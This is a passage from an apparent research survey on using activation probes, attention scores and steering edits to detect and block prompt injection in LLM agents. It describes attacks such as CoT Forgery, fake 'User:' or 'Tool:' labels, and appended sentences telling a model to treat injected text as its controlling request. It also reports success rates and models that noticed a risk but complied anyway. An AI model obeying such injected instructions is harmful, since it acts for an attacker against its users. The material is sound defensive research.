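Relative representations avoid this problem. They describe each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations for shared reference inputs, called anchors. With one injected anchor, one clean anchor and similarity measured by dot product, injected text becomes (1, 0) and clean text becomes (0, 1) in both models, so the same probe works in each. Using 300 anchors raised the average cross-model AUROC for Llama and Mistral to 0.94.

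A learned mapping can also predict one model's activations from another's. *Context–Answer Metamodels* used activations from Qwen2.5 to predict the average activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 while they answered. The predictions were only slightly less accurate than those based on the target model's own activations. Different models can therefore contain much of the same information even when a probe's weights don't transfer directly. Neither method has yet been tested on injection probes.

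### How to isolate a family effect

To compare families, researchers would first need every model to read the same transcripts. The main scores in both injection studies come from each model's own runs, and agents that choose different tools read different text. In Dong and colleagues' data, 22.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's moments followed an injected tool output, compared with 12.8% of GPT-oss-20B's.

A better experiment would run each model on every other model's transcripts and train a separate probe on each model's activations. If the scores depended mainly on which model processed the transcripts, the activations would be the likely cause. If they depended mainly on which model produced the transcripts, the agents' behavior would be the cause. Dong and colleagues did part of this by running Qwen3-8B on transcripts from several models. The full experiment should also include clean twins and look-alikes,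 choose layers on a separate application, and use both plain text and each model's own template.

A comparison between families would also need more models in each. When tested against clean twins in seen applications, the standard probes for the two Qwen models differ by 0.14 and those for the two Nemotron models by 0.05. These pairs give a standard deviation of about 0.07 between models of the same family. With two models per family, the difference between two family averages would have a standard error of about 0.07, so the comparison could easily miss a true difference of 0.10. Eight models per family would reduce the standard error to about 0.04. These figures are rough because two pairs are too few to estimate the usual spread within a family well.

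To find what causes a difference between model families, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one respect. They could test the effect of post-training by comparing base and post-trained versions of a model on the same plain text, and the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes with the same design and training data. Testing the effect of architecture would require models trained in the same way but with different kinds of layers, similar to the three models that Enouen and Galhotra used to study positional encoding.

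## Does the readable signal mark an instruction's presence or its influence?

A probe that separates the poisoned bill from a clean one could be detecting that the bill contains an instruction, that the model treats this instruction as if the user had written it, or that the agent is about to make the transfer. These often occur together, but not always.

A probe trained on exposure labels is trained to detect whether an injection is present. If it gave every injection the same high score, it would separate injections from clean text perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but would separate successful attacks from failed ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Gupta and Tembey cite a less extreme case from *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026). Across six models, a detector of injections reached an AUROC of 1.000, but the same score reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, compared with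 0.953 for a probe trained on success labels.

Dong and colleagues also found success harder to read than exposure in Qwen3-8B, with AUROCs of 0.825–0.891 for success and 0.959–0.976 for exposure. They examined 634 turns in which their probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

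Different information can be readable from the activations at two tokens, even when both tokens can attend to the whole request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last template token before the reply in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each layer, they scored an activation h by its cosine similarity to two averages:

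score = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average accepted harmless request)

At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to those for refused harmful requests, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests, so the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

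The researchers also added each direction to the model's activations, a technique called steering, and asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, but adding the refusal direction left it at no.

The template tokens also affect behavior. When Zhao and colleagues removed those that follow the request, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

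This may help explain why Doda's final-token probes missed many jailbreaks. If those probes partly detect refusal, a jailbreak that suppresses refusal would lower the score even though the harmful request is still there. The same split between harmfulness and refusal may not hold for injections, because an agent that ignores an injection usually continues with its task without refusing anything.

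### How role probes work

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) use a probe to measure whether a model represents text as coming from the user, the system message, a tool or its own reasoning. To train the probe, they put the same web text between the template markers for each role in turn. At each token, the probe gives every role a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

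Because the words are the same in every role, the probe can't learn the roles from style or topic and has to learn how the markers change the activations. The tests instead keep the markers fixed and change the style. In an attack called CoT Forgery, the attacker puts text that imitates the model's own reasoning between user markers.

In a representative example, CoTness was near 0% for ordinary user text, averaged 75% for the model's real reasoning, and reached 64% for the forged reasoning. When the researchers reworded the forged reasoning in a plainer style, its CoTness dropped sharply and the model refused the request. Writing style can therefore change activations in much the same direction as real role markers do.

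Across 626 forgery attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Rewording a text changes many things at once, but another experiment changed only a plain-text label, such as "User:" or "Tool:", in front of the same injected command. Success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

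### Five detectors on successful and failed injections

Gupta and Tembey tested adapted versions of five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt contained a trusted task, such as summarizing a document, and some external content. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. Language models judged an attack successful if the reply materially did what the attacker wanted. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

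| Method | What it learned to detect | Where it reads |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Injected prompts | Last prompt token |
| J-Lens | Injected prompts, from attack-related concepts | Up to four tokens in the injection, the marker that opens the reply, a prefilled "I" and the first 20 reply tokens |
| Attention Tracker | Attention shifting away from the trusted task | Attention from the last prompt token |
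| Role probe | The role of a piece of text | Up to 16 tokens in the external content |
| Exposure probe (Dong and colleagues) | An injection in the latest tool output | Last prompt token |

J-Lens converts activations into words that the model may be about to use, then checks for words such as "injection" and "fraud". The role probe measures how much the external content resembles a system message. Attention Tracker uses attention weights instead of activations. For a few selected heads, it computes

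focus = attention to the task / (attention to the task + attention to the external content)

and its score is one minus the average focus. The table gives each method's AUROC for successful and failed attacks, both against the same harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
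| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

In both models, PIShield and J-Lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three methods do the reverse. A single score for all attacks does not show this difference. By that score, the exposure probe was the best method on Qwen (0.836) and the worst on Gemma (0.683).

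### Do signals nearer the reply say more about success?

Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to the formation of the reply may contain more information about an attack's success. If "closer" refers to the readout position, the results don't fit. J-Lens is the only method that reads the reply, yet it does better on failed attacks than on successful ones. The reverse is true of the role probe, which reads only the external content. PIShield and the exposure probe both read the last prompt token but show opposite patterns.

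Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that readout timing alone can't explain the results, and they put more weight on what each method measures. But PIShield and the exposure probe both learned to detect the presence of an injection, so what they measure can't fully explain the results either. The two methods also use different layers and training data. PIShield was trained on prompts that resembled the test prompts, while the exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo runs.

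The idea that the signal marks an instruction's influence works best for Attention Tracker, which directly measures how much the last prompt token attends to the external content. But the content's share of attention can also grow with its length, so the score may partly reflect how long the attack is.

The choice of attacks could also affect the comparison. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all made the same way, by adding a sentence telling the model to treat the external instruction as the controlling request. These strengthened versions make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, but 234 of the 569 on Gemma.

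A simple bound shows how much this could matter. Suppose all 234 strengthened attacks on Gemma scored above every harmless prompt. For Attention Tracker, the other 335 successful attacks would then have an AUROC of

(0.887 − 234/569) / (335/569) ≈ 0.81

which is still well above the 0.636 for failed attacks. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the exposure probe, also above its score for failed attacks. For the role probe it gives 0.66, below the 0.757 for failed attacks, so the recipe alone could account for its pattern on Gemma. It could also account for the patterns of PIShield and J-Lens there, if those methods gave the strengthened attacks low scores. On Qwen, 53 attacks are too few to reverse the order for any method.

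The remaining successful and failed attacks can still differ in wording, length and type. The comparison also lacks an AUROC for successful versus failed attacks, which would directly measure how well each method predicts success.

Gupta and Tembey conclude that detection can depend strongly on the prompt template, but they don't report scores for the same attacks in a second template. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured only a small effect of prompt format on a probe that distinguishes instructions from data in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 with the model's own chat template, 0.965 with a different wrapper and 0.948 in plain text.

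### Testing use with activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation and observing the output. In the banking example, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on the clean bill and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run it on the poisoned bill, put the saved activation in the same place, and let the later layers continue from there.
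3. Check whether the model has become less likely to make the attacker's transfer.

Patching the last token at the last layer always produces the clean bill's next word, because that activation alone determines the prediction. After a patch in an early layer, attention can still bring the instruction back from the unpatched tokens. The layer at which patching starts to work is therefore the most informative result. A random change of the same size is a control, since any large disturbance might disrupt the attack.

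### When readable and used information come apart

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John who should. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether models get this right, using 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct correctly answered only 25.0% of questions about "promised" sentences, although the best linear probe identified the right person 90.3% of the time.

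The researchers then patched in activations from other "donor" sentences of the same type and language. They measured how often this corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered the donor sentence correctly, minus how often it did so when the model had answered the donor sentence incorrectly. The table shows the results for "promised" sentences.

| Model | Best probe layer | Best patching layer | Net share corrected |
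|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Patching works best at or near the probe's layer in the base models, but ten layers later in the instruction-tuned ones. Steering Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the probe's direction corrected none of its wrong answers.

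The ten-layer gap is only preliminary evidence about instruction tuning. Only Qwen3-0.6B appears in both versions, and in the 14B model the effect was similar from layer 22 to layer 27. The patching tests also started at the probe's best layer, so they couldn't have detected an earlier peak. In every model except the largest, the probe relied heavily on specific verbs and may have detected the word "promised" without encoding who leaves.

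In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar gap in small models that complete nested bracket sequences. After "([", for example, the square bracket has to close first. Linear probes could partly read how many brackets were open and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the two directions that best encoded this distance had no effect on accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random attention link.

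But the models seem to use the probes' directions elsewhere. When Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the query and key vectors, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing a direction in only one place can therefore fail to show that a model uses it somewhere else.

A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses, as in the division experiment by Saurez and colleagues. *LatentTriad* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for agents, tested a Qwen model on prompts that left it to work out what an operation would affect. The model answered 94.53% of questions about risk correctly when it could write up to 512 tokens, but a linear probe on its activation before it acted reached only 53.12% on the same prompts. When the prompts stated what the operation would affect, the probe reached 89.84%.

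### The dispute over the role direction

Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated the main role-confusion experiments on gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction. The next step was to test whether CoTness causes CoT Forgery to succeed or only correlates with its success.

Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but barely changed the success rate on 16 harmful questions. As a control, Mogford steered along the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have had a strong effect. Steering away from success lowered the rate for forged reasoning only from 75% to 62%, and steering plainly worded text toward success didn't raise its rate at all. The steering may have been too weak to change the model's decision, so the first result doesn't show whether CoTness matters.

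Patching the forged text's activations with those of the plainer version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. Two other findings, neither of which Mogford considers decisive, suggest that CoTness accompanies success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the activations of the forged and reworded texts lay outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness no longer predicted success among texts in the same style.

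In a reply, one of the role-confusion paper's authors said that the probe's direction measures perceived role and does not cause the model's behavior. The causal claim rests on the experiment with fixed commands, in which the label changes both Userness and success. This argument requires the label to affect success only through perceived role. The author argues that any plausible alternative would be part of role identity. But if "role" covers everything about the label that affects compliance, the claim becomes hard to test.

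A different direction does change compliance in gpt-oss-20b. It is the average difference between a command's activations when it follows a fake user label and when it follows a fake tool label. Adding this direction at layer 11 to commands with the tool label raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. This is good evidence that the label works partly through the activations of the command's own tokens. But the direction could include effects of the label other than perceived role, and the experiment doesn't test writing style.

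### Where injected text affects the action

Yu and colleagues compared prompts such as "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". The command to calculate is an instruction in the first prompt and data in the second. Some prompts put the command in quotation marks, and the strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role seen in training. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B, while a baseline using length, position and formatting reached 0.508. The probes therefore detect more than position, but they may still rely on words such as "execute" and "summarize", which the baseline does not use.

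In an easier test, a probe distinguished the classes perfectly by layer 4 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. To find where activations affect the action, Yu and colleagues patched the activation at the last prompt token in 100 pairs of requests, each with one request for the weather and one for a calculation. They replaced the whole activation, only its component along the role direction, or everything except that component. The table shows how often the model switched tools.

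| Layer | Whole activation | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The role is thus readable well before patching along its direction changes the model's choice. But both requests in each pair are genuine user instructions, so they shouldn't differ in role. The role direction must therefore also affect the choice of tool, so the result doesn't show that perceived role determines the action.

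For attacks in AgentDojo, the researchers instead used the average difference between runs in which the agent obeyed the injection and runs in which it resisted. With d as this direction and μ as the average of d·h on harmless prompts, the edit is

h ← h − λ · max(0, d·h − μ) · d

where λ sets its strength. They applied it at different tokens in 96 runs per model, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 22 in Llama.

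| Token position | Qwen: probe AUROC | Qwen: attacks that succeed | Llama: probe AUROC | Llama: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84.4% | – | 83.3% |
| Last prompt token | 0.972 | 31.3% | 0.955 | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 0.842 | 28.1% | 0.835 | 30.2% |
| Last token of the tool output | – | – | 0.858 | 44.8% |
| Random token | 0.504 | 83.3% | 0.502 | 82.3% |

The last prompt token is easier to read than the injected text, at least when the probe uses an average over the injected tokens. Edits at the two places work about equally well, differing by only three runs out of 96 in each model.

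An edit at a single token can also stop working at later layers. At layer 24 in Qwen, 54.2% of attacks still succeeded after the edit, and 84.1% did in runs with at least three steps. Editing the whole tool output at that layer lowered the overall figure to 32.3%. The model may still get the instruction from tokens that the single edit leaves unchanged.

The role direction from the controlled prompts helped predict whether attacks would succeed, but editing along it barely changed how many did. At layer 20, it separated successful from failed AgentDojo attacks with an AUROC of 0.727, without retraining. Editing along it at that layer left 33.8% of attacks in the Slack environment successful, compared with 34.6% without an edit. Editing along the direction computed from the outcomes of Slack attacks lowered the success rate to 21.2%.
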